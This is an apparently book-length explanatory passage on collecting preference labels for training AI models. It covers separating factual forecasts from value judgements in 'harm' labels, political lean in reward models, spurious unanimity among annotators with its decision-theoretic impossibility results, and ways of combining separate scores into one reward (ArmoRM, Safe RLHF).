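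Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) extended the distinction to the training of chat systems in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They think "alignment" is an empty signifier, a term from political theory for a word that people can rally around because it has no settled meaning. They classify projects by whether the instructions define the quality that annotators judge, and by whether that quality is broad ("better") or specific ("harmless").

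By this classification, OpenAI's 2020 summary project asked a broad question with a fixed standard, because it asked which summary was best and explained at length what makes a summary good. In its LaMDA project, Google asked about specific qualities and defined safety by its own principles, but also told annotators to use common sense. In its early work, Anthropic named specific qualities and mostly left workers to decide what they meant. When Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had people attack a model to expose its faults, they wrote, "We do not define what 'harmful' means".

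Some projects mixed the two approaches. Ganguli's team still measured how often annotators agreed with each other and with the researchers, although we should expect people to disagree when they apply their own ideas of harm. Kirk and colleagues also note that some qualities hardly need a definition. They quote a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for "horse" reads "Everyone can see what a horse is". Length hardly needs a definition, and perhaps the worst kind of harm doesn't either, since few annotators would need a guideline to reject advice on killing someone. The lack of a definition causes more trouble in milder and more disputed cases.

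### What "harmful" asks annotators to judge

To call a reply harmful, an annotator usually has to forecast what will happen if someone acts on it and decide which of those effects are bad. A simple formula separates the two parts:

expected harm = sum over all effects of (probability of the effect × how bad it is)

Estimating how likely each effect is requires factual judgement, while deciding how bad it would be and how much expected harm makes a reply "harmful" requires normative judgement.

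Suppose a reply tells a parent that her daughter can go to school once the medicine has brought her temperature down. Ana calls this harmful and Beth doesn't. If Beth thinks the girl is no longer infectious, while Ana expects three classmates to fall ill, they disagree about medicine, and a nurse could tell them who is closer to the truth. But if Beth also expects three classmates to fall ill and thinks a few ordinary colds matter less than a parent's lost wages, a nurse has no special authority to settle the disagreement.

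A developer could find out which it is by giving both women the nurse's estimate and asking again. If Beth changes her answer, the disagreement was probably about the forecast. If she doesn't, she may weigh the effects differently or she may not believe the nurse, so the developer should also ask for her own estimate. Then the nurse can supply the forecasts for the whole dataset, and a sample of parents can say how bad each effect is.

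When annotators are told to judge by their own views, each one supplies both the forecast of the consequences and the values, so we can't separate the two from her label. Giving annotators a fixed standard helps with the values, but it may still leave the forecast to people who can't make one, such as annotators who know too little about nuclear reactors to judge a request about them.

Someone has to decide which effects count as "harm" before the nurse can forecast it, and that decision is a value judgement. If the list includes infections but leaves out lost wages and missed lessons, even a perfect forecast will be biased towards keeping the girl at home.

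Some objections to a reply don't fit the formula. An annotator may think it wrong to deceive the parent even if the lie would calm her and leave nobody worse off. The annotator might still tick "harmful" because the form offers no other way to object. Projects that use one label for every kind of wrong will mix these judgements with the forecasts.

Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the evaluation in words like "harmful" can be cleanly separated. Bernard Williams called concepts such as cruelty and courage "thick" because they both describe an act and evaluate it. R. M. Hare thought that we could always separate the two. John McDowell doubted it, since a person who didn't share or at least understand the evaluation might be unable to predict which new cases the word would cover. If McDowell is right about "harmful", no list of effects will reproduce how people use the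 word.

The experiment on rule-breaking gives this doubt some practical support, because people's verdicts didn't match a list of features even when the rule consisted only of those features. As a precaution, a developer can collect forecasts, ratings of badness and direct verdicts for the same sample of replies. If the formula predicts the verdicts well, the developer can use it for the rest of the data. If it doesn't, the developer can examine the replies where it fails, which may involve an effect that the list left out or a moral objection that has nothing to do with effects.

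### Reward models trained on facts

Asking separate questions can also fail later, if a model learns more than facts from factual labels. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true answers above false ones, then used them to score political opinions.

The researchers used four datasets. FEVER contains statements based on Wikipedia, SciQ consists of science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions designed to draw false answers from language models. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, a set of 4,000 simple true and false statements that any adult should be able to tell apart. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained each of the 12 combinations of model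 and dataset five times, on different portions of the data.

For the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs and a sustainable future, and the right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

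A reward model that had learned only to recognise facts should have scored left-leaning and right-leaning opinions about equally. In 11 of the 12 combinations, however, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also favoured left-leaning statements.

The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated a general lean and an adjustment for each topic, and the table shows their sum. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

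| Topic | Trained on facts | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

Both kinds of model leaned right on taxation, although the sums are small and may not differ reliably from zero. On the death penalty, the models trained on facts leaned right and the others leaned left.

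Fulay and colleagues looked for political content in the training data, since a few partisan "facts" could have caused the lean. They searched for political keywords, read what they found, and had GPT-3.5 check a sample of 1,000 examples from each dataset. About 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets concerned politics, mostly without taking a side. They removed this material before training, so it can't explain the lean.

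They also tested whether wording could explain the results. If false statements in the training data contained more words like "no" and "not", and right-leaning opinions did too, a reward model could give the opinions lower scores because of their wording. The researchers therefore trained a very simple model that only counted sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, its political lean resembled that of the reward models, so wording may well explain the results for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs.

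The researchers did not reach a conclusion about the cause. They also warn that an AI model wrote the political statements and could have introduced its own bias, and that their idea of left and right is largely American. They add that they tested only reward models, and a chatbot trained with one might behave differently.

### An artefact of the data

The lean may come from the statements rather than from anything the models learned about truth or politics. In the pair about clean energy, the left-leaning statement is hopeful and the right-leaning one is a complaint. A reward model could prefer hopeful statements, and a count of short word sequences would not detect that preference. The pairs may also be uneven in other ways. A small Google model that the researchers used to classify the statements gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right-leaning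 ones only 0.65 of being conservative.

Even if this explanation is correct, developers could still have good reason to collect factual labels separately. They would need better statements, such as pairs in which supporters of each side describe their own views, and would have to check the training data for patterns in wording. The same precautions would help with the fever replies, where true medical statements might be more cautious than false ones.

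### Associations from pretraining

A language model may learn in pretraining that people who state scientific facts correctly also tend to hold certain political opinions. Training it as a reward model to score correct factual statements higher could then make it score those opinions higher too, even if no annotator judged a political opinion.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that values can survive in this way. Ten leading reward models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love".

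The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between these models and ones built on Alibaba's Qwen. Fulay and colleagues generated at most a few thousand pairs of simple facts and falsehoods, so the original model's associations could easily have persisted.

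Christian and colleagues identify pretraining as a source of bias in reward models, and mention that Fulay's team had left the source of the political lean open. But Christian's team measured achievement, relationships and moral themes such as care and authority, not political left and right, so it is still an inference that pretraining contributed to the lean Fulay's team found.

Evidence about the political content of pretraining data is also indirect. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified nearly 300,000 documents from the pretraining data of OLMo 2, another open model, as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents made up 4.2 per cent and right-leaning ones 1.5 per cent. But Pythia was trained on different data, and training on many left-leaning documents doesn't by itself teach a model to associate them with truth.

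Other results fit this explanation less well. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that language models were close to neutral on political questionnaires before their developers trained them to follow instructions, and moved left afterwards. An association could exist in a model without affecting its answers until later training, but nobody can establish that with a questionnaire alone. The study also found that size made little difference among open instruction-trained models. But Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found that larger models leaned further left on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties. The link between size and political lean that Fulay's team saw is therefore uncertain.

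If pretraining is the cause, asking annotators separate questions is not enough, because the model will still link the two kinds of judgement. A reward model trained only on nurses' verdicts on doses might still score one answer to the school question above another. One remedy is to add pairs of opposing opinions to its training data and label each opinion as the better one half the time, which teaches the model to score the two equally. Another is to pick out individual factual claims in a separate step and have the factual model score only those, so that it never receives the moral advice.

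### A real link between facts and politics

Some political claims are also factual claims, and the evidence may favour one side. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that this is why truthful models lean left. He cites Fulay's result and suggests that the models followed the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health, a consensus that people on the far right reject more often. If so, a model that gave both sides equal credit would look neutral only because it was less honest.

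He makes a similar argument about harm. Developers train models to avoid harm and unfairness, which liberals emphasise, but don't instruct them to respect loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who call this a bias are arguing against alignment itself. His article contains no new experiments.

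The argument about honesty is sound for factual claims, such as the claim that people have caused recent global warming. It is much weaker for the opinions that Fulay's models scored. Evidence about the climate can't establish that a government should subsidise clean energy, because that also depends on how much people value future benefits, low taxes and free markets. The results for each topic don't fit his explanation well either. If the models had been following scientific evidence, we would expect them to lean furthest left on climate change, but the models trained on facts leaned much further left on labour unions. Scientific consensus also doesn't obviously explain why the same models leaned right on the death penalty.

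*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar unevenness in chat models, most of which held strongly partisan positions that differed from issue to issue. A model's average lean can hide this, so a developer checking whether facts influence political scores should look at each issue separately.

Hagendorff's argument about harm gives developers a reason to collect normative judgements separately. If models lean left because their developers chose to train them on harm and fairness, a different choice of values would give a different result. A representative sample of the public might add loyalty or authority, or might give these little weight. The lean would then depend on whose values the developers used, and alignment would not inevitably produce it.

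But if some factual claims do favour one side, labelling opposing statements half and half becomes dangerous. It would suit two opinions about subsidies, but with two claims about the cause of global warming it would teach the model that a truth and a falsehood deserve the same score. Someone has to separate the factual claims from the opinions first. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), a study of how political personas change a model's internal representations, uses separate sets for this or a similar reason, with 360 disputed statements for truth and 300 actions for morality.

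A fairer test of Fulay's result would use factual claims that are popular with each side, half of them true and half false. For example, it is true that nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, and this claim is probably more popular on the right. A reward model that had learned to distinguish true claims from false ones should score it above a false claim that is popular on the left. If the model scored the left's claims higher whether or not they were true, it would have learned a political association. The researchers could test pure value statements separately, and a model trained only on facts should score both sides' statements about equally.

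A developer could run the same check on the factual reward model for the fever replies before using it in training. The developer would write two replies that give the same medical facts but end differently, one advising the parent to keep the girl at home for the sake of other families and the other excusing the parent for sending her in, and then compare their scores.

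## When annotators agree for incompatible reasons

Two annotators, Maya and Ruth, compare a reply that advises sending a feverish girl to school with one that advises keeping her at home. The replies give the same medical facts, and both annotators prefer the one that advises sending her. Maya thinks the girl is probably not contagious but would be horrified if classmates fell ill. Ruth is fairly sure the girl is contagious but thinks a few colds matter less than a day at school. They give the same label even though they disagree on both the medical question and the moral one.

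Economists and philosophers call this spurious unanimity, which means agreement on a choice among people whose beliefs and values both differ, so that the differences cancel out. A simple formula shows how this happens. Count a day at school as 1 and a day at home as 0. If p is the probability of contagion and w is the weight an annotator gives to her classmates' harm, then

value of sending her = 1 − p × w

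| | p | w | Value of sending her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.1 | 5 | +0.50 |
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.55 |
| Average p and average w | 0.5 | 2.75 | −0.375 |

Both women get a positive value, so both would send her. But if a developer averages their probabilities and their weights separately, then applies the formula, the result is negative, which favours keeping her at home. Economists have studied this conflict in public decisions for decades. A brief search found no work that applies their theorems to preference labels, so applying them to Maya and Ruth is an inference.

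### The duel and the bridge

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. A man who puts his chance of winning at q values the duel at q − 5(1 − q), so he prefers to fight only if q is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Both prefer to fight because each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. They can't both be right, and if they had similar beliefs, at least one would back out.

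The duel is a problem for the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that the principle is too broad. He imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to end their old way of life, and welcome that. The rest expect only a little more convenience and want the old way of life to survive. Everyone supports the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it.

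Mongin argues that anyone who decides for a group needs reasons, and that a preference alone is not a reason, because it may come from a passing taste or from overlooking some of the consequences. The organisation therefore has to look at people's reasons, which conflict in this case. It may still build the bridge, but only after judging for itself which group's reasons are better. Mongin assumes throughout that everyone is rational.

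Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose one person thinks an event is likely, another thinks it is unlikely, and they rank two outcomes in opposite orders. Both will like an option that leads to the first person's preferred outcome if the event happens and the second person's if it doesn't, because each expects to get the outcome they prefer. Mongin shows that, under standard decision theory, there are infinitely many of these cases whenever two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes differently.

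People can even agree on a voting rule for incompatible reasons. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule, because each side believes more than two thirds of voters share its view. A public panel that votes on how to settle its own disputes could do the same.

### Why a group can't follow every unanimous choice

In Bayesian decision theory, a person i has a probability P_i(s) for every possible state of the world s and a utility U_i for every outcome. She ranks an option a, which leads to the outcome a(s) in state s, by its expected utility:

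EU_i(a) = sum over all states of P_i(s) × U_i(a(s))

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could choose in the same way, with a probability P_0 and a utility U_0 of its own. They assumed that P_0 depends only on the members' probabilities and U_0 only on their utilities, and that the rule for combining probabilities respects unanimity. They also assumed the Pareto principle:

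if EU_i(a) > EU_i(b) for every member i, then EU_0(a) > EU_0(b)

They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets these conditions. One member's probabilities become the group's, whatever the others think.

Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, which a journal published in 1995, reached a similar result for a single group with fixed beliefs and values. Maya and Ruth can show why. If the group's score is to follow every choice on which they agree, it has to be a weighted sum of their expected utilities:

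λ_M × EU_M(a) + λ_R × EU_R(a)

But a group with its own probability, and with weights α and β on the two women's values, would calculate

sum over all states of P_0(s) × [α × U_M(a(s)) + β × U_R(a(s))]

If the options are varied enough, these formulas match only when P_0(s) × α = λ_M × P_M(s) and P_0(s) × β = λ_R × P_R(s) in every state. Probabilities add up to 1, so α must equal λ_M and β must equal λ_R. If both weights are above zero, P_0 must equal both P_M and P_R, and the group would have to believe that the risk of contagion is 10 per cent and also 90 per cent. The formulas can therefore match only if one woman is given no weight. The problem disappears if the women have the same beliefs. It also disappears if they have the same values, because the group can then average their probabilities.

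Mongin also considered a stronger Pareto principle, under which one person's preference determines the group's when everyone else is indifferent. The group then cannot ignore any member, so a group ranking is possible only if the members' probabilities or utilities are identical.

### Vague beliefs

Few annotators could put an exact number on the risk of contagion, so we might hope the theorem fails for people with vaguer beliefs. An earlier result by Danan and colleagues was mildly encouraging. It showed that when each person has a range of plausible probabilities, a group can give everyone some weight as long as at least one probability is plausible to all of them.

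Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found that this isn't enough if people consider some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. The group then has to ignore someone unless everyone considers the same probability most plausible. Suppose Maya and a colleague both think the risk could be anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent, but Maya finds 10 per cent most plausible and her colleague 12 per cent. If their values differ, the group still has to ignore one of them.

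Indecision can be spurious too. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, who compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other the values are reversed. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the probability is 0.8, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 0.2, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good.

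The average value of the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that gave both people equal weight would prefer the status quo at any probability. Yet it seems natural that society shouldn't call the status quo better when neither person does. Kurata and Nakamura proved that respecting this kind of shared indecision generally means ignoring someone's values, even if everyone has the same range of beliefs. In annotation, two people who mark a pair as too close to call may likewise be unsure for opposite reasons.

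### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by respecting unanimity only where people also agree on the probabilities. They call an option a lottery if everyone assigns the same probability to each of its possible outcomes. Their restricted condition is that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. They proved that this condition holds exactly when society combines beliefs and values separately:

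P_0 = v_1 × P_1 + … + v_n × P_n, where the weights v add up to 1

U_0 = k_1 × U_1 + … + k_n × U_n

Surprisingly, a condition that applies only when people agree on probabilities also determines how society should combine beliefs that differ. The proof starts with an event that everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues show that society's probability for every other event must then be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

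The two men disagree about who will win, so the duel is not a lottery in this sense. With equal weights, each man's average chance of winning is 50 per cent and the average utility of either man's death is −2, so society would rank the duel below calling it off. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no argument for the duel, not that anyone should stop it. They credit the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with a similar point about experts in 1968. He noticed that every expert could prefer one option even though their average probabilities and utilities favoured the other, and he thought the averages were the better guide.

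The theorem does not specify the weights, so giving Maya and Ruth equal weights is an extra assumption. A developer could add a nurse to the group and give her all the weight on probability and none on values. With an average w of 2.75, the formula would then favour sending the girl if the nurse put the risk of contagion below 1/2.75, or about 36 per cent.

The weights on values matter just as much. In the table, a day at school is equally valuable to both women, so Maya's strong feelings about infection dominate the average. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) defends a rule that averages beliefs equally but first rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. If the only possible outcomes are school with an infection, a day at home and school without an infection, Maya's utilities become 0, 0.8 and 1, and Ruth's become 0.5, 0 and 1. With p at 0.5, sending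 the girl to school scores 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, while keeping her at home scores 0.8.

Under Brandl's rule, the averages support the choice that Maya and Ruth both made. A developer can't claim to have discovered a "real" joint preference by averaging, because the result depends on how the developer compares the strength of Maya's feelings with Ruth's.

### What agreement between annotators shows

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator disagreement, label drift and a preference for confident wrong answers among the problems with preference data. A developer who checked for disagreement would find nothing wrong with Maya's and Ruth's labels. If half the annotators were like Maya and half like Ruth, they would all choose the same reply but split evenly on whether the girl is probably contagious.

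Asking Maya and Ruth again wouldn't expose the problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues use repeated questions to find labels that don't reflect a real preference, but they could both give the same answer every time and mean it. The reward model can't correct for their reasons, because it ranks replies by how often they win and this reply always wins.

The hidden disagreement would matter once the facts became clearer. Suppose another parent writes that a doctor has put the risk of contagion at 90 per cent. For Maya, sending the child is now worth 1 − 0.9 × 5, or −3.5, so she would keep the child at home, while Ruth would still send her. A reward model trained on the unanimous label might have learned that sending a feverish child to school is fine, which only half its annotators would accept in this case.

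How far the separate averages depart from the annotators' own verdicts depends on how their beliefs and values vary together:

value from separate averages = average of the individual values + covariance of p and w

The covariance is negative when people who think infection is more likely tend to mind it less. For Maya and Ruth, the average of their own values is 0.525, and adding the covariance of −0.9 gives −0.375. If p and w were unrelated across a large group of annotators, both methods would give the same answer. A developer could ask a sample of annotators for both p and w to measure how much is cancelling out before deciding whether to worry about it.

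Agreement for different reasons is sometimes harmless. One annotator may choose a reply for its warmth and another for its layout, without either being wrong. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare this kind of agreement to swapping an apple for a banana. Both sides gain because their tastes differ, and tastes can't be mistaken. A bet on the price of oil is different because the two sides agree to it only because their beliefs are incompatible.

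Mongin also objects to some agreements where nobody disputes the facts. In another version of his bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each accepts the bridge with both effects. Mongin thinks their agreement settles nothing, because someone still has to judge whether the effects are good. For labels, his objection seems right about moral reasons but too strict about taste, because a developer has little reason to investigate why two people like the same layout.

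### Overriding a unanimous choice

Separate averaging can lead a developer to reject the reply that every annotator chose, which seems arrogant. Mongin and the 2004 paper claim only that such an agreement isn't binding, and neither recommends overriding it automatically. Other economists have proposed narrower tests for deciding which agreements to set aside.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* would respect an agreement if there is some single belief under which everyone would still make the same choice. Kurata and Nakamura consider a stricter test, based on work by Billot and Qu, in which everyone must still agree when they use each other's beliefs.

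| Test | Duel | Sending the girl to school |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on the probabilities | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone would still agree using the others' beliefs | Fails | Fails, since Maya would get −3.5 |
| Some shared belief would lead everyone to agree | Fails | Passes at any p below 0.2 |

The fever agreement is therefore less clearly spurious than the agreement to duel. No single belief could persuade both men to fight, but Maya and Ruth would both send the girl if they believed the risk was below 20 per cent. A developer who can consult a nurse doesn't need to average the women's guesses. If the nurse puts the risk at 10 per cent, the developer can keep the label even though Ruth was wrong about the medicine. If the nurse puts it at 50 per cent, Maya would change her mind, and the developer should ask both women again.

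Whether a developer should follow a unanimous choice also depends on the annotators' role. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a people's decisions are legitimate because the people made them. He accepts that a unanimous vote can be legitimate even if the voters' preferences differed. By the same reasoning, a developer who has promised to be bound by the annotators' choices should follow a unanimous one, whatever their reasons, but this doesn't apply to a developer who wanted only evidence from them and made no such promise.

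Consent is a weaker defence in annotation than in a duel, where the duellists risk only their own lives. Maya and Ruth are choosing advice that other parents will read, and other people's children may catch the illness.

### Finding out what annotators believe

A developer cannot separate an annotator's beliefs from their values using a preference label alone, because the label reveals neither. Maya's choice shows only that p × w is below 1 for her. Even if she reported exactly how much she preferred the reply, the developer would learn only that p × w is 0.5, and a risk of 50 per cent with a weight of 1 would fit that equally well.

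Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* describes an insurer in nearly the same position. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit a panel of experts' probabilities, so it asks them to rank possible insurance policies and tries to combine the rankings. Mongin also discusses a harder problem, where the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. Money, for instance, may matter less to someone who is about to die. Choices alone may then not determine a person's probabilities, however many we observe.

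One method Mongin examines is to ask people what they would prefer if the probability were a given number. A developer could ask Maya whether she would still send the girl if the risk were 15 per cent, then 25 per cent, and so on. She would switch at 20 per cent, which shows that her w is 1/0.2, or 5. Ruth would never switch, which shows only that her w is no more than 1. Mongin warns that people may be unable to make sense of a preference based on a probability they don't believe. The question seems manageable when a nurse gives the number, but less so when it concerns something like the long-term effects of a policy.

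People may also misreport their beliefs to get the result they want, as *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) points out. Suppose Ruth knows that the developer will average the two probabilities and use a w of 2.75. If she reports a risk of zero instead of 90 per cent, the average falls from 50 to 5 per cent and the formula favours sending the girl, as she wants. As with Borda count, an organised group is more likely to try this than a crowdworker. A test that checks only whether some shared belief could support the choice has an advantage here, because the developer needs to know people's values but not their beliefs.

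### When annotators know different things

Averaging can also go wrong when everyone is honest and shares the same values. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. To put numbers on it, suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that the two of them together drew an even number of white balls (none or two). Someone who drew a black ball will answer 90 per cent, because that is the chance that the other person also drew black. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10 per cent.

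If both answer 10 per cent, the average of their answers is also 10 per cent. But the observer can infer from these answers that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. This is a counterexample to the rule of averaging beliefs and to the principle that an observer should accept a probability judgement on which everyone agrees. Mongin shows that it also undermines the Pareto principle when we restrict it to people who share both beliefs and values.

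The same thing could happen with the feverish girl. Suppose two annotators would each put the risk of contagion at 10 per cent from the prompt alone, and both give harm to classmates a weight of 1.5. One knows that an infection is going round the local schools, and the other recognises the girl's rash. If each fact is six times as likely when a child is contagious, each annotator raises her estimate to 40 per cent. Both would send the girl, because the value of sending her is 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4. But if the two facts are independent evidence, together they raise the estimate to 80 per cent, and the value of sending her falls to −0.2. The label is then wrong even though the annotators agree on both the probability and the values.

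Arithmetic averages also cause trouble when new evidence arrives. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group must combine probabilities geometrically, by multiplying them instead of adding them, to learn from evidence as a rational person would. Suppose the girl tests negative, a result three times as likely if she isn't contagious as if she is. If the developer averages Maya's and Ruth's probabilities and then takes the test into account, the risk falls from 50 to 25 per cent, which favours sending her. If each woman takes the test into account first, the probabilities become about 4 and 75 per cent. Their average is 39 per cent, which favours keeping her at home. With a geometric average, the answer is 25 per cent in either order.

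No formula can recover evidence that an annotator never reported. In the urn example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then work out that both balls were white. Developers could likewise let annotators share what they know about the medicine before choosing a reply, though Mongin suspects that harder cases would take many rounds of discussion. Developers should also record each annotator's estimate before the discussion, because the answers are no longer independent afterwards, and five annotators may give the same label because one colleague persuaded the rest.

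## How separate judgements are combined into one reward

Suppose nurses have checked the facts in Replies A and B, a sample of parents has judged whether each reply treats people decently, and other annotators have judged the style. Reinforcement learning still needs one number for each reply, so someone has to decide how much each judgement counts. Collecting judgements separately postpones that decision and makes it easier to see, but doesn't remove it. Coyne acknowledges this about his own proposal, but argues that a single reward always contains a weighting, whether or not anyone has stated it.

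These invented scores, from 0 to 10, show how the choice of rule can change the verdict.

| Reply | Accuracy | Decency | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 9 |

B's 4 for accuracy is for an error about the dose. If B were wrong only about the syrup's flavour, the nurses might give it an 8.

### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

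reward = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × decency + w₃ × style, where the weights add up to 1

With equal weights, A gets 6.3 and B gets 7. Averaging UltraFeedback's four aspect scores also weights them equally. If accuracy has half the weight and the other two qualities split the rest equally, A gets 7 and B gets 6.25. A scores higher than B once accuracy has more than about 41 per cent of the weight.

Anyone can read and dispute a rule that weights the separate scores, but the effect of each weight also depends on the scale of the scores it applies to. If nurses rarely score a reply below 7 while style scores run from 1 to 10, style will decide most comparisons even when the weights are equal. Real reward models differ far more than this. *reward-lens* (2026), a set of tools for examining reward models, reports typical gaps between two replies of 4 to 10 points for one model and 0.02 to 0.10 for another.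 A developer who added the two models' raw scores would in effect ignore the second model.

The usual remedy is to subtract each score's average and divide by its standard deviation. The weights then depend on how much each quality varied in the data used for rescaling, so developers also set the weights when they choose that data. Rescaling also doesn't stop good style from making up for a dangerous error, as happened in the fever rubric.

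### Weights that depend on the prompt

No pair of fixed weights could satisfy the annotator who wanted warmth in a letter of condolence and accuracy about a dose. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore let the weights change with the prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, first predicts 19 separate ratings for a reply, such as correctness, helpfulness and verbosity. A small neural network, the gate, then reads the prompt and produces a weight for each rating:

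reward = g₁(prompt) × rating₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × rating₁₉

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get most of the weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and very little when the prompt is a mathematics problem.

For a medical question, a gate might give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and decency and style 0.2 each, so A gets a reward of 7.4 and B gets 5.8. For a letter of condolence, it might weight accuracy at 0.1, decency at 0.4 and style at 0.5. Two letters with the same scores as A and B would then get rewards of 5.3 and 8.1.

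The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so all replies to the same question get the same weights. This means the gate can't penalise a reply that gives the wrong dose more than one that gives the wrong flavour, so the accuracy scores have to reflect how serious each error is.

To train the gate, ArmoRM's developers froze the rest of the model and fitted the gate to ten datasets of overall preferences, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This last step reintroduces the overall label and its faults. If annotators missed the wrong dose and chose Reply B, training would shift weight from accuracy to style for similar questions. Like the sign constraints in the sycophancy experiments, non-negative weights stop the model from penalising accuracy directly, but accuracy's weight could still fall almost to zero.

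Most of ArmoRM's ratings rose with the length of the reply, and no set of non-negative weights could remove this correlation. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings until the correlation disappeared. Like the length adjustment on Chatbot Arena, this can lower a long answer's score even when the answer deserved the higher one.

### A limit on one score

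A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is tolerable than how many points of warmth a point of safety is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. They trained a reward model on the first and a "cost model" on the second, then looked for the language model with

the highest average reward, subject to: average cost ≤ limit

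A limit needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack, so crowdworkers also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. They counted a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model learned to score unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below zero.

The same method could limit factual errors. Suppose the cost is 10 minus the accuracy score, so A has a cost of 1 and B a cost of 6, and the reward is the average of decency and style, so A earns 5 and B earns 8.5. If every reply must have a cost of 4 or less, only A is allowed. Dai and colleagues began with a strict limit on every reply, but such a limit is hard to guarantee for everything a model might write, so they limited the average cost instead. With an average limit of 4, and ignoring the penalty for drift, the model with the highest average reward writes B 60 per cent of the time, because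 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4. A parent who asks once will probably get the wrong dose, even though the model meets the limit.

To enforce the limit, training uses the score

reward − λ × cost

and raises λ when the average cost is too high or lowers it when there is room to spare. In the example, λ settles at 0.7, where both replies score 4.3. That is equivalent to giving accuracy 41 per cent of the total weight, the tipping point of the fixed sum. A limit is therefore another way to choose a weight. The developer decides how much error to accept, and training finds the weight that achieves it.

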